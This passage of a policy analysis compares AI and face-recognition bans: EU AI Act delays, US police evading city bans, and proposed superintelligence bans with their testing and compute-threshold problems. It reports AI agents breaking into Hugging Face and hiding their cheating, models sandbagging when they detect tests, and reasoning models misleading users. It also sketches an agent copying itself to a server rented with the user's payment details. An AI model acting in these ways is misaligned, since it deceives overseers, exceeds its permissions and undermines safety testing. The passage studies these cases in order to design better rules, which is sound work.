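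The training duty is the closest comparison, because it began on the same day as the first eight bans. Legislators have since weakened it, although *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the amendments, claims that they rolled back nothing already in force. Companies originally had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but now they only have to take measures to help staff develop that knowledge. According to the recitals, the old duty was a burden, especially for smaller companies, and did not suit every business. It applied to almost every company that used AI at work, so many companies had a reason to want it weaker.

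The EU postponed the high-risk duties mainly because the system for applying them was not ready. The recitals cite late technical standards and slow preparations by national governments. The Commission also missed its 2 February 2026 deadline for guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* links that delay to the amendments. *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation*, the Commission's announcement of the deal in May, presented the new dates as a way to have standards and other tools in place before the duties apply.

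Wording did contribute indirectly to that delay. A duty to make a system "appropriately" accurate is hard to follow until someone decides how accurate a hiring tool needs to be, and the technical standards were supposed to set that level. A company can stop scoring people's social behaviour without a technical standard. Broad duties may therefore be more likely to be postponed when they depend on detailed guidance that arrives late.

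Two other provisions complicate the contrast between narrow and broad rules. The requirement to mark AI-generated content is fairly specific, but legislators delayed it for systems already on the market. They kept the broad duties for the most capable general-purpose models, which have led to more visible enforcement than the bans. The Commission's AI Office sent developers the first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set concerned safety and security. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data.

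The AI Office began using its new powers within four weeks, while no authority is known to have opened a case on the first eight bans in 22 months. The Office's requests for information are only a first step, however, and it may never fine anyone. The difference probably has more to do with who enforces the rules than with how they are worded. Developers of general-purpose models answer to a single office with its own staff, and those that sign the Code of Practice have detailed commitments to follow. Enforcement of Article 5 falls mostly to national authorities, several of which have not been set up yet.

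The bans also benefited from taking effect before the high-risk duties. Legislators could postpone those duties before anyone had to obey them, but weakening the first eight bans would have meant legalising a practice that was already forbidden. That is harder to defend in public, particularly for social scoring or emotion recognition in schools.

The deepfake ban had even stronger political support. Few politicians would want to vote for undressing apps or systems that make images of child abuse, and some had a personal reason to act. Entrevue cites Agora research that identified fifty European parliamentarians as targets of deepfake pornography. A vaguely worded ban might have passed just as easily in the spring of 2026.

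The bans also threatened fewer businesses than the high-risk duties, which will apply to banks that use AI to score borrowers and employers that use it to sort job applications. These companies had good reason to ask for more time. Hardly any large European company depends on social scoring or on scraping faces from the internet. The ban on live face recognition is a harder test of whether the bans will last, because police forces want the technology and governments can change the law for them.

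## Did American bans on police face recognition last?

American cities began banning police face recognition more than five years before the EU restricted it, so they have the longest record of binding, narrow bans on one AI technology. Police usually start with a security camera image of a suspect, and software searches a database of millions of photographs for similar faces. An officer then chooses among the possible matches, sometimes dozens of them. By May 2024, at least seven innocent people, six of them Black, had sued over arrests that followed a false match, according to MacMillan (2024) in the Washington Post.

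San Francisco passed the first ban in May 2019, when its legislature, the Board of Supervisors, voted 8 to 1 for an ordinance stating that the danger face recognition poses to civil rights "substantially outweighs" its benefits, as VentureBeat's *San Francisco supervisors vote to ban facial recognition software* (2019) reported. The San Francisco Administrative Code forbids city departments to obtain, keep, access or use face recognition or "any information obtained" from it. The ordinance is mainly a ban on use, because a department may still own a device with the feature built in if it cannot delete the feature and does not use it.

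Oakland, California, and Somerville, Massachusetts, passed bans the same year, and California, Oregon and New Hampshire blocked face recognition on police body cameras, according to Policing Project's *The growing world of face recognition legislation* (2019). More cities passed bans during the protests of 2020, after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd.

The Security Industry Association, a trade group, counted 21 cities or counties, plus Vermont, that had voted by May 2024 to prohibit police use of face recognition. Its later *Guide to State and Local Laws on Facial Recognition Technology* (2025) lists 13 states and 23 local jurisdictions, but includes laws that allow the technology under conditions. Trackers also disagree about what counts as a ban, and Tech Policy Press put Vermont among the states with lesser limits, such as a warrant requirement. The totals suggest that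 many local bans survived, but new bans could also have replaced repealed ones, and the outcomes of individual laws varied widely.

| Limit on face recognition | Start | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, all city departments | 2019 | Still in force, with weaker rules around it |
| Oregon and New Hampshire, body cameras | By 2019 | Still in force at the end of 2024 |
| California, body cameras | 2020 | Expired in 2023 |
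| New Orleans, city police | 2020 | Loosened in 2022 |
| Virginia, local police | 2021 | Replaced in 2022 |

### Repeal and expiry

Virginia's near-ban lasted about a year before legislators replaced it with guidelines that Biometric Update's *Facial recognition moratoriums, bans and un-bans wash across the United States* describes as subjective and open to broad police use.

New Orleans adopted its ban after the police admitted that they had hidden their use of face recognition from the city council for years, according to EPIC (2022), a privacy group that campaigned to keep the ban. In July 2022, during a surge in violent crime, the council voted 4 to 2 to let officers request face recognition searches when investigating violent crimes (Police Magazine, 2022). The mayor and several civic and business groups wanted the change. A clearer definition would not have saved the ban, because its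 opponents objected to what it clearly prohibited.

California's moratorium lapsed in 2023 without a repeal. A 2022 bill would have made it permanent, according to Biometric Update's *The tide on face biometric bans is turning … and keeps turning*. Reason Foundation's *Our privacy laws need upgrades to address the spread of facial recognition* notes that no statewide rule for body cameras replaced it. Oregon and New Hampshire kept similar restrictions. Because California's limit had an end date, its opponents only had to prevent a new law. Limits with end dates can still last, and Congress has renewed its yearly clause against edited embryos for about a decade, but police forces wanted face recognition much more than anyone wanted edited embryos.

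### Searches by other agencies

San Francisco officers got around the ban by asking other agencies to run face recognition searches for them. *Addendum to the Inagural SFPD Annual Surveillance Report* (Scott and Steeves, 2023), the police department's log, describes requests in 2020 and 2021 to a regional intelligence centre and to the police in neighbouring Daly City. The requests concerned robberies, an assault and a stabbing, and none produced a match. The department held its first training on the ordinance in September 2020, more than a year after the ban took effect. In January 2021 it told every officer in a bulletin that getting face recognition information from outside agencies was unlawful. One officer made two more requests that June, so not knowing the law could excuse only the earlier requests.

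In 2021, before the department published its log, Secure Justice, a non-profit whose director helped draft the ordinance, obtained documents about outside searches. The group sued the city in July 2024. The San Francisco Standard's *SFPD skirted facial-recognition ban, lawsuit says* (2024) reports that the group's records show at least seven further requests by at least six more officers, some of whom titled their emails "Facial Recognition". A police spokesman told MacMillan that the requests in the department's log had broken the ordinance. The city imposed no consequences on the department, and the spokesman would not say whether it had disciplined anyone.

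Austin's police got more results from the same method. The city's 2020 resolution also covers "information obtained" from face recognition, and exceptions for imminent danger need the city manager's approval. MacMillan found that officers had nevertheless received results from at least 13 searches by police in Leander, a nearby suburb, and had explicitly asked for at least six of them. One officer replied "That's him!" to a set of photographs, and prosecutors later charged the man with aggravated assault. The Washington Post discovered the searches through public-records requests and confidential sources. Austin's police department said it would investigate, but had announced no penalty when the article appeared.

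The wording in both cities already covered these outside searches, although people often call them a loophole. San Francisco does have a gap, because officers may use results they did not request if the department records them in its annual report. Chesa Boudin, a former district attorney, claimed that the police sent pictures of suspects to neighbouring forces, which might then run a search on their own initiative. The department called this an "outlandish conspiracy theory", but the director of the regional intelligence centre said that his analysts always pass on a lead when they find one.

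Some other bans left wider gaps. The Markup (2021) examined 17 early bans and described exceptions that police believed they could use. Pittsburgh council member Ricky Burgess called his city's ban "window dressing" in 2020 and warned that the city's police would keep using Pennsylvania's state system.

San Francisco police are known to have made about a dozen requests for face recognition searches over several years, which is few for a large force. The ban may well have prevented most searches, but the count includes only cases that left a record. Investigators rarely mention face recognition in their reports, and prosecutors in most places do not have to tell defendants about it. Officers who broke the ban therefore faced little chance of detection and no known penalty.

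### Live alerts in New Orleans

New Orleans had a much larger breach after it replaced its ban with conditional permission. The 2022 rule allowed searches only in specific investigations of violent crime and, Bolts reported, only as a last resort. It did not let police scan crowds for wanted people.

Project NOLA, a non-profit founded by a former detective, ran live face recognition for the New Orleans police from early 2023 until April 2025. It collects video from more than 5,000 cameras on private property, according to WBHM's *Live cameras are tracking faces in New Orleans. Who should control them?*, and over 200 of its cameras could recognise faces. When one of these detected a possible match with a list of wanted people, an app alerted officers on their phones. Biometric Update's *New Orleans debates real-time facial recognition legislation* reports that the arrangement contributed to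 at least 34 arrests and that the police did not tell the council about it. Officers had an obvious reason to prefer the alerts, because they arrived automatically, while a lawful search had to be requested for a particular case.

Journalists again uncovered the practice. The New Orleans police paused the alerts after questions from the Washington Post, according to Axios' *New Orleans may be first U.S. city to use live AI facial* (2025). Even so, Project NOLA's cameras helped in the search for ten men who escaped from the city's jail that May, according to ASIS International's *Facial Recognition Technology in the Crosshairs*. Bruce Reilly, of a local advocacy group, wrote in The Lens' *It is time for New Orleans to pause on surveillance technology* (2026) that nobody had been held accountable.

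The council then considered a proposal to legalize live face recognition. It would have let the police or an outside operator watch public places and send alerts, but not for immigration enforcement. Its sponsor withdrew it in August 2025 after several postponements, citing a need for further study and questions about a new state immigration law, according to Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025). The 2022 limits therefore stayed in force after their most serious breach, mainly because the council could not agree to relax them.

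Even a complete ban on police face recognition searches would not stop private businesses, such as casinos, from running their own. In The Lens' *Recognition is powerful. Accountability is even more powerful* (2026), a charity worker describes how a casino's face recognition wrongly linked him to a crime and the casino gave the information to the police. He hired a lawyer to seek an apology.

### Weakening a ban without repealing it

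San Francisco's prohibition is more than seven years old, and the police department's website still describes it as current law. But in March 2024 voters weakened the rules around it by approving Proposition E, which exempts police drones and public safety cameras from much of the surveillance ordinance. It also lets the police use other new surveillance technology for a year before they propose a policy for it. Semafor's *San Francisco arrives on the “late freight” to surveillance tech* (2024) links the change to residents' anger about crime, homelessness and drugs.

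A 2025 audit by the San Francisco Controller's Office, *The City Should Consider Risk-Based Monitoring of Surveillance Technology*, found that the city had never assigned anyone to monitor compliance. It also found that 31 technologies, 22 of them belonging to the police, had been in use since 2019 without the required policy. The auditors added that the drones exempted by Proposition E could include face recognition, so the ban may now be narrower than it looks.

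Enforcement depends heavily on private lawsuits. Someone affected by a breach must give the city notice and 30 days to correct the problem before suing, and can recover legal fees after winning. In September 2025 Supervisor Matt Dorsey and two colleagues proposed ending the right to recover those fees. According to The Voice of San Francisco, Dorsey called the ordinance "absurdly detailed and onerous" and accused Secure Justice's director of using it to benefit himself. His concern about lawsuits over paperwork is reasonable, but few people could afford to sue over a secret search if they had to pay their own lawyers even when they won.

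That bill was still pending in July 2026, when the supervisors voted 7 to 4 for a 362-page revision of the city's codes (Mission Local, 2026). One provision in the proposal required audits of surveillance technology every five years instead of every year, according to the San Francisco Public Press. Such changes attract less attention than a vote to legalise face recognition, but they make breaches harder to discover and punish.

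The police have also bought a partial substitute, BriefCam, which searches hours of video for people and vehicles. They began using it in August 2026. Cybernews' *San Francisco wants to police its people with Israeli-made tech* reports that the city's version leaves out face recognition, but that critics fear officers could track people by traits such as height, gender and race. The ban still works as a way to prevent false matches between faces, but BriefCam undermines it as a way to let people walk through the city without the police following them, much as embryo models undermine the 14-day limit.

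### Do conditions work better than a ban?

Several states allow face recognition with safeguards. Montana and Utah require a warrant for most police uses, and Maryland limits it to investigations of serious crimes, according to ID Tech's *States Advance Facial Recognition Laws Amid Absence of U.S. Federal Regulation* (2025). A warrant creates a court record, which makes it easier for a defendant to discover the search.

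Lawton, Oklahoma, set conditions for police face recognition before buying any software. According to Biometric Update's *Police policy on facial recognition use earns OK in Lawton*, every search would need a case number and leave a permanent record, and officers could not arrest anyone on a match alone. That last rule addresses wrongful arrests more directly than limiting the crimes for which police can use the software. In one New York case described by Jones (2026), police arrested a man who was eight inches taller than the offender and had been twelve miles away. But the rule still depends on officers checking the evidence properly, and Lawton's policy has no track record yet.

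There is no good comparison of wrongful arrests or crimes solved under bans and under rules that allow face recognition with conditions. Police in New Orleans had a lawful option and still relied on forbidden alerts for two years, which is evidence against the hope that police will obey a rule because it leaves them such an option. But Project NOLA gave them an opportunity that police in most cities did not have.

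The best evidence for conditional permission comes from cameras that read licence plates rather than faces. San Diego's council reviews its permission for police surveillance tools every year. In November 2026 it voted unanimously to withdraw permission for the plate readers, five months after a majority had supported them, according to KPBS's *City Council withdraws SDPD's Flock authorization, but cameras remain* (2026). The police had used the system to track an officer and a domestic violence victim during an internal investigation, although the department denies that this was misuse. The cameras will stay up until the city and the company agree on their removal. But the department lost a tool it valued, which is a heavier consequence than any that followed the known searches in San Francisco and Austin.

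Public questioning also led to a police moratorium on face recognition in Milwaukee, which had neither a ban nor a policy. At a hearing in February 2026, a member of the city's Fire and Police Commission asked whether officers were still having other agencies run searches for them, and a police inspector said they were. The department announced the moratorium the next day, as Morales and Gutierrez (2026) report in *How public concern stopped facial recognition technology in Milwaukee*. The department called it voluntary, but commissioners had openly discussed ordering the chief to stop, according to Jannene (2026) in *Facing Pushback, MPD Halts Use of Facial Recognition Technology*.

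Tempe, Arizona, has tried to back a ban with the penalties that San Francisco's lacked in practice. City employees who break Tempe's October 2026 ban on plate readers can lose their jobs and face civil or criminal penalties, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Tempe becomes first Arizona city to ban automated license plate reader cameras* (2026). A detective who asked a neighbouring force for help would then risk losing their job, but only if someone checked the detective's emails.

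## Can a dangerous capability be defined and tested well enough to ban?

An AI developer may train a model for months without knowing whether it will be able to do something the law forbids, and may still be unsure after testing it, whereas police officers know when they are running a face recognition search. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, now before the US Congress, would nevertheless make certain capabilities a crime. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the bill on 23 September 2026. It would permanently ban artificial superintelligence, pause work on other advanced AI, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence.

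### What the superintelligence bill would forbid

The bill defines superintelligence in two ways, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. The first definition covers an AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains". The second covers an AI capable of destroying or disempowering humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government.

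Individuals who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years. Sanders and Casar's summary of the plan, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, compares this with the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", having to dissolve and give up their charters (MeriTalk, *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*, 2026). The criminal penalties also cover reckless violations, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), so prosecutors would not have to prove that a developer meant to build a forbidden system.

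The sponsors changed their definition within three weeks. Their summary from early September covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", including systems that somebody could easily modify to do so. By 23 September, the definition required a system to exceed human performance in most domains. An example with invented figures shows how much this matters. Suppose testers give a model 100 cognitive tasks from many fields and compare its work with that of three groups of people.

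| Compared with | Model does better | About equal | Model does worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| An average adult | 80 | 5 | 15 |
| A typical professional in each field | 40 | 15 | 45 |
| The best expert in each field | 10 | 5 | 85 |

Under the wording of 23 September, the model is illegal if "human" means an average adult but legal if it means a typical professional. Under the earlier wording, it might be illegal under either definition, because it equals or beats the professionals on 55 tasks. The choice of tasks also matters, because current models can write research-level proofs and very large programs but still fail at some visual puzzles that people find easy. A test with more puzzles and fewer proofs could therefore make a banned model legal.

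The second definition is closer to the danger but even harder to test, since nobody can safely run an experiment to see whether a system could overthrow a government. Britain's Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in September 2026, has the same problem. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) connects the two bills with a growing fear that AI will escape human control. The British definition, quoted in Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, covers systems that can seriously damage national security because they can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective relevant human authorities". A hacking program that shut down the emergency call centres might meet that definition without being more intelligent than anyone. The campaign group ControlAI drafted the British bill, and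 bills of its type rarely become law.

### Six warning signs

The American bill would also ban "superintelligence precursor characteristics", traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. Reason reports that the bill lists six, and that nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of them, including inside a company. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) and Reason describe five of these traits, each of which has both clear and doubtful cases.

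| Trait | Clear case | Doubtful case |
|---|---|---|
| Automating or greatly accelerating AI research | A model that designs and trains its own successor | An assistant that writes half of a laboratory's code |
| Helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons | A model that guides a novice through making a pathogen | A model that teaches university virology |
| Getting round restrictions to hack into computers | An agent that breaks into another company's systems | A tool that security testers use on a client's network |
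| Deceiving humans | An agent that hides its cheating from its supervisors | A program that bluffs at poker |
| Modifying its own functions | A model that retrains itself | An agent that edits its own file of instructions |

Two of the clear cases resemble a real incident. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 to look for answers that would help them complete an assignment, and they tried to hide their cheating, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

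Reason argues that the bill would therefore outlaw today's leading models. The sponsors' press release supports this reading, stating that AI models "can automate research to build smarter AI" (reproduced in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*). A few days earlier, Barrett (2026), in *AI is now building its own successor*, reported similar disclosures from leading AI companies. In November, the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because the company was using AI in its research. Lawyers could argue about whether this "greatly" accelerates research, but as Reason points out, the word "automate" has no such qualifier.

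The sponsors may partly intend this result. Casar said the bill would immediately halt some dangerous capabilities, including AI's ability to develop new AI in place of humans. He also told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he hoped for medical breakthroughs. Those aims conflict if a model that helps a laboratory find medicines can also do AI research.

The bill is unlikely to pass Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, although some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind support it. Casar has since proposed a narrower "skinny bill" against only recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly builds better AI. But the present bill uses that term only once and never defines it, according to Reason. If legislators defined it as AI building more advanced versions of itself "without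 human input", the phrase Common Dreams uses, a company could comply by having an employee click to approve each step.

### When has an AI copied itself?

Self-replication seems easier to define than superintelligence, because a system either copies itself or does not. The Beijing scientists wrote in 2024 that no AI system should copy itself without explicit human approval and assistance. Three cases show what a court would have to decide.

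If a company runs a nightly script that copies a model's weights to a backup server, this is not self-replication, because the model has done nothing. But if the model had written the script at the company's request, it would have helped to produce every later copy, with approval that someone gave once and then forgot.

In the second case, a user tells an agent to finish a large programming job by morning and to use as many helpers as it needs, and the agent starts 50 copies of itself. The user approved helpers in general but not a number, and did not assist with the copying. The Beijing wording requires both approval and assistance, so a literal reading would forbid this, although companies already sell products that work this way.

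The third agent receives the same job with no mention of helpers. It calculates that it will run out of time, rents a server with the user's payment details and starts a copy there. This is the behaviour that worries the scientists, but the agent uses much the same commands as the second agent. The difference is what the user had allowed, and an inspector can establish that only from records of the instructions.

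The word "copy" is also ambiguous. When an agent starts a helper, it usually opens another session with a model that stays on the developer's computers, which adds an agent without copying the weights. A ban on copying weights would not cover this, while a ban on starting new sessions would cover every product that uses teams of agents. A more workable rule might forbid agents from moving their weights to, or starting copies of themselves on, computers their operators have not authorised, and require operators to keep logs that would reveal violations.

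That rule limits behaviour. A ban on the *ability* to self-replicate would cover far more, because copying a file and starting a program are basic computer skills. In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University reported that agents built on two downloadable models, from Meta and Alibaba, made working copies of themselves in 50 and 90 percent of trials when told to. Those models are now old and weak. The ability also depends on where a model runs, since an agent that cannot reach its own weights cannot copy them. A developer could therefore comply with a ban on the ability by improving its computer security without changing the model.

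### Testing a model directly

Few existing AI bans contain a numerical threshold, but a capability ban needs some way to decide when a system has the banned capability. The most direct way is to ask the model to do the banned task, or a harmless equivalent, and see whether it succeeds.

A test can prove that a model has a dangerous ability, but not that it lacks one. If a model fails a task 100 times out of 100, we can be 95 percent confident only that its true success rate is below about 3 percent. A service that received a million such requests could still fulfill up to 30,000 of them. Attackers can also try repeatedly. A model that succeeds in 2 percent of attempts has an 87 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, so a law against models that "can" do something has to specify the number of attempts.

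Results also depend on the tester's skill. A model that fails when somebody just asks it a question may succeed when it has better instructions, a web browser or some extra training on similar tasks. Others may discover these methods only after the model is on sale. A law could deal with this by specifying in advance how much effort testers should make. For example, it might ban a model if a team of qualified testers with $100,000 and one month could get it to perform the task. The result might change with a different budget, but a developer could at least find out whether its model was banned.

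Testing is also difficult because models increasingly detect when they are being tested. A model can then behave well only during the test, or deliberately perform badly so that it appears to lack a dangerous capability. Testers can make the test look like ordinary work, or train the model on the task so that it has less opportunity to underperform, but neither method is certain to work.

Criminal penalties could discourage thorough testing. A developer who finds signs of a banned ability and goes ahead anyway is reckless, because they knew about the risk. A competitor who tested less would have less evidence against them. The superintelligence bill's penalties would therefore work better alongside a duty to let independent testers examine every advanced model. Anthropic's old promise to pause created a similar incentive to test less.

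### Counting computing power

Regulators can avoid some of these difficulties by limiting the computing power used to train a model, measured in operations (the additions and multiplications that the chips perform). This number is a proxy for the model's ability, but a developer can calculate it before training starts, and an inspector can check it against the company's chips and electricity bills.

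| Text | Threshold in operations | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty, November 2025 | 10²² | Training needs approval and monitoring |
| Draft treaty, November 2025 | 10²⁴ | Training is forbidden |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, 2026 | 10²⁵ | Development pauses until the new department has staff and rules |
| Senate bill S. 2938, 2025 | 10²⁶ | The model counts as an advanced AI system in a federal testing programme |

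The highest threshold in the table is 10,000 times the lowest. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) gives the figure for the Sanders and Casar bill, and Congress Docket gives the one for S. 2938. The Secretary of Energy could replace the S. 2938 threshold with another definition if Congress agreed. The draft treaty comes from Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that wants to postpone superintelligence, possibly for decades. They chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, two models that anyone can download, took about 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ operations to train. The treaty would have forbidden training either of them, but both fall below the threshold in the Sanders and Casar bill.

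Scher and colleagues would also forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, an advanced Nvidia AI chip, outside monitored sites. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, and developers typically get about half of that in practice, so 16 chips perform about 7 × 10²⁰ operations a day. They would need around four years to reach the treaty's absolute limit, which makes it impractical to secretly train a model past that limit on one such set of chips. But they would reach the lower threshold, above which training needs approval, in about two weeks. Inspectors could therefore miss some training that needs approval, though probably not the training that the treaty forbids outright.

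The main weakness of a fixed compute limit is that developers keep finding ways to build more capable models with the same computing power. Suppose training becomes three times as efficient every year. After two years, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations would be as capable as one that had needed 9 × 10²⁴ at the start, which is more than either of the downloadable models used. To keep the permitted capability constant for four years, the treaty's members would have to cut the limit by a factor of 81, almost to the level at which monitoring began. Britain's 14-day limit on embryo research does not have this problem, because the rate at which embryos develop stays the same.

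Scher and colleagues know this, and propose two remedies. Members could change the thresholds, and would also ban research that makes progress towards superintelligence or weakens verification. The research ban brings back the problem of definition, because members would have to decide which mathematics or computer science papers count as such progress. Research is also harder to monitor than chips, which are expensive and come from a few factories. Inspectors would have to rely partly on interviews and whistleblowers.

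A limit on the computing power used in training also misses whatever a developer adds afterwards. A finished model can perform better with better tools or more time to work on each answer, and neither changes the number of operations used to train it. Computing power is therefore most useful for deciding which models a regulator should examine, and less reliable for defining what is banned.

### Measuring how well a model predicts text

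On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each one. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the measure, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

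Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. The model gives each possible continuation a probability, and testers look at the probabilities it gave to what actually came next:

**Perplexity = 1 ÷ the geometric mean of those probabilities**

If a model gives the correct next words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their geometric mean is the cube root of 1/64, or 1/4. Perplexity is the inverse of that mean, so the model scores 4. On average, it was as uncertain as someone choosing between four equally likely words. Better predictors score lower, down to 1 for a perfect one, so a limit would set a minimum score that no model may go below without safeguards.

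The measure is useful because it gives a single number, takes little computation and, unlike a limit on computing power, accounts for more efficient training. It also tends to improve smoothly as a model grows, so a company can often forecast when its model will reach a limit. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan led some of the research that established this pattern in 2020.

Kaplan nevertheless criticised the proposal in Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December 2026. He argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A company could, for instance, train a model to predict the test passages badly while leaving its other skills intact. He also argued that a limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. This can make a model much better at programming or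 hacking without making it better at predicting text, so the model would become more dangerous without crossing the limit. More reinforcement learning might also make models less trustworthy, since Scher and colleagues report that models trained to reason at length are especially prone to exploiting unintended solutions and misleading their users.

Anthropic competes with OpenAI and might prefer a measure that suits its own models, but Kaplan also published the company's perplexity figures and offered to work on the idea. His objections are persuasive against using perplexity alone. There is also no obvious place to set a limit based on human ability, because language models already predicted text better than people by 2022, when no one thought them superhuman in general. The "adequate safeguards" that would let a company exceed a limit are as open to interpretation as those in the EU's ban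 on sexual deepfakes.

### Red lines without a trigger

These problems are behind a dispute about red-line campaigns. Critics argue that many of the proposed lines have no trigger, meaning an observable event that shows the line has been crossed and determines what must happen next. A ban on systems that humans cannot control reflects a common fear, but an engineer could not use it to decide when to stop training. The critics want campaigners to be able to name the thresholds and early warning signs they would prohibit. Otherwise, they warn, companies will write definitions that their own products happen to meet.

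The organisers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines, who leave exact definitions to scientists and diplomats, reply in effect that political agreement should come before the wording. This order has some merit. If campaigners had published a limit of 10²⁴ operations, the debate might have been about that number, which would soon have been out of date. The members of the chemical weapons treaty agreed on a broad ban and separate lists, and could still add Novichoks to those lists two decades later.

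However, other agreements show the risk of leaving details until later. Governments banned biological weapons in 1972 and are still negotiating over how to verify the ban. The EU adopted its duties for high-risk AI before the technical standards existed, and then had to postpone those duties. Agreement may also be shallow if each government has a different line in mind. The organisers can leave the exact numerical threshold until later, but before asking governments to sign, they should be able to say what kind of evidence would show a breach and who would collect it.

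A trigger can also be too easy to avoid. In 1994 Congress banned many semi-automatic "assault weapons" and defined the rifles partly by features such as folding stocks and bayonet mounts. Manufacturers removed some of the features and kept selling otherwise similar rifles. An AI law that defined a dangerous model by its score on one published test would encourage developers to avoid the ban in a similar way.

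### Leaving the line to a regulator

Legislators who cannot define a dangerous capability can create a regulator and let it decide. Sanders and Casar propose this for everything short of superintelligence. After the pause, developers of advanced AI would need a charter from the new department, would have to submit their plans before starting work, and would need the department's final approval before deploying a system.

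Three less drastic proposals rely even more on a regulator. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create one in the Commerce Department to evaluate models and would let the government block dangerous ones. All three would leave stronger state laws in place, and none had become law by 4 December 2026.

| Proposal | What distinguishes it |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
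| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (a discussion draft with one Republican backer) | Puts government evaluators inside AI companies, makes developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, and lets the government limit how fast capabilities grow |

Whether companies need a regulator's approval to release a model, or the regulator only has the power to block it, matters most when the regulator is short of staff. Suppose it can examine ten models a year and companies finish thirty. If companies need approval, twenty models have to wait. If they may release a model unless the regulator objects, those twenty are released without a thorough examination. Requiring approval therefore gives companies a reason to ask for a well-funded regulator, while they benefit from a weak one if it can only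 block releases.

Approval before release still comes late for some dangers. A model that automates AI research is most useful to the company that built it, which can use it before release, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. The proposed SAFE AI Act would place evaluators inside companies, where they would have a better chance of noticing such problems. But most of the proposal's measures would not start for 18 months. To limit how fast capabilities grow, the government would also first need a way to measure them, and tests, computing power and perplexity all have problems as measures.

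Under delegation, Congress does not have to predict the technology, and a regulator can replace a useless test in weeks. But delegation also gives power to officials whose superiors may not want them to use it. President Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that "we will only encourage superintelligence", as Common Dreams reported. A regulator under a president with that view could have every power in the SAFE AI Act and never find a model dangerous. A short list of abilities for which the regulator must refuse approval would limit this risk, although officials could still choose lenient tests.

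### Abilities that serve both attack and defence

Even with perfect tests, a regulator would still have to decide what to do about dangerous abilities that are also useful. Sanders and Casar want their department to supervise the removal of capabilities such as "conducting unauthorized cyberattacks". But whether an attack is authorised depends on the computer's owner, so testing the model can't settle it. A model that can break into a bank's network to find weaknesses for the bank can also break in for a thief.

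Whether attackers or defenders gain more from a model that can find software flaws depends on who gets access and when. If defenders get it three months before everyone else, they can find and fix flaws that attackers would have exploited. If both get it on the same day, attackers have an advantage wherever repairs are slow, as they often are in hospitals and small companies. For hacking, a rule about who may use a model and when therefore makes more sense than a ban on the capability. This reasoning is weaker for biological weapons, because people may wait months for a vaccine, while a software company can release a fix overnight.

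Controlled access works only while the developer controls the model. Once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can run it on their own computers, train it to stop refusing requests and pass it on. Tests for such a model should therefore measure what it can do after somebody has removed its safeguards. The sponsors' early summary suggests a similar approach by referring to systems that somebody could "easily" modify, though a law would have to define "easily", perhaps by cost.

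A ban can do much less once a model's weights have been published. The superintelligence bill forbids possessing a system with a listed trait, so if testers found one in a popular downloadable model, everyone with a copy would possess it illegally. The authorities could order American websites and cloud companies to delete the model, but they could not find every copy on a private hard drive or reach copies abroad. Scher and colleagues would mostly let people keep using existing models and focus on the chips needed to train more powerful ones. Governments that want to forbid an ability outright would have to test for it before the weights are published, and allow for the likelihood that users will later get more out of the model than the testers did.

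## What happens when countries draw the line in different places?

Nearly all the companies that build the most capable AI models are in the United States or China, so most other governments cannot inspect these models before release unless the developer cooperates. They still write rules for these models, and the rules differ widely. The August 2026 survey by Schwab and colleagues compares the rules in twenty jurisdictions, including Peru, Kenya, Japan and the European Union.

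### What twenty jurisdictions forbid

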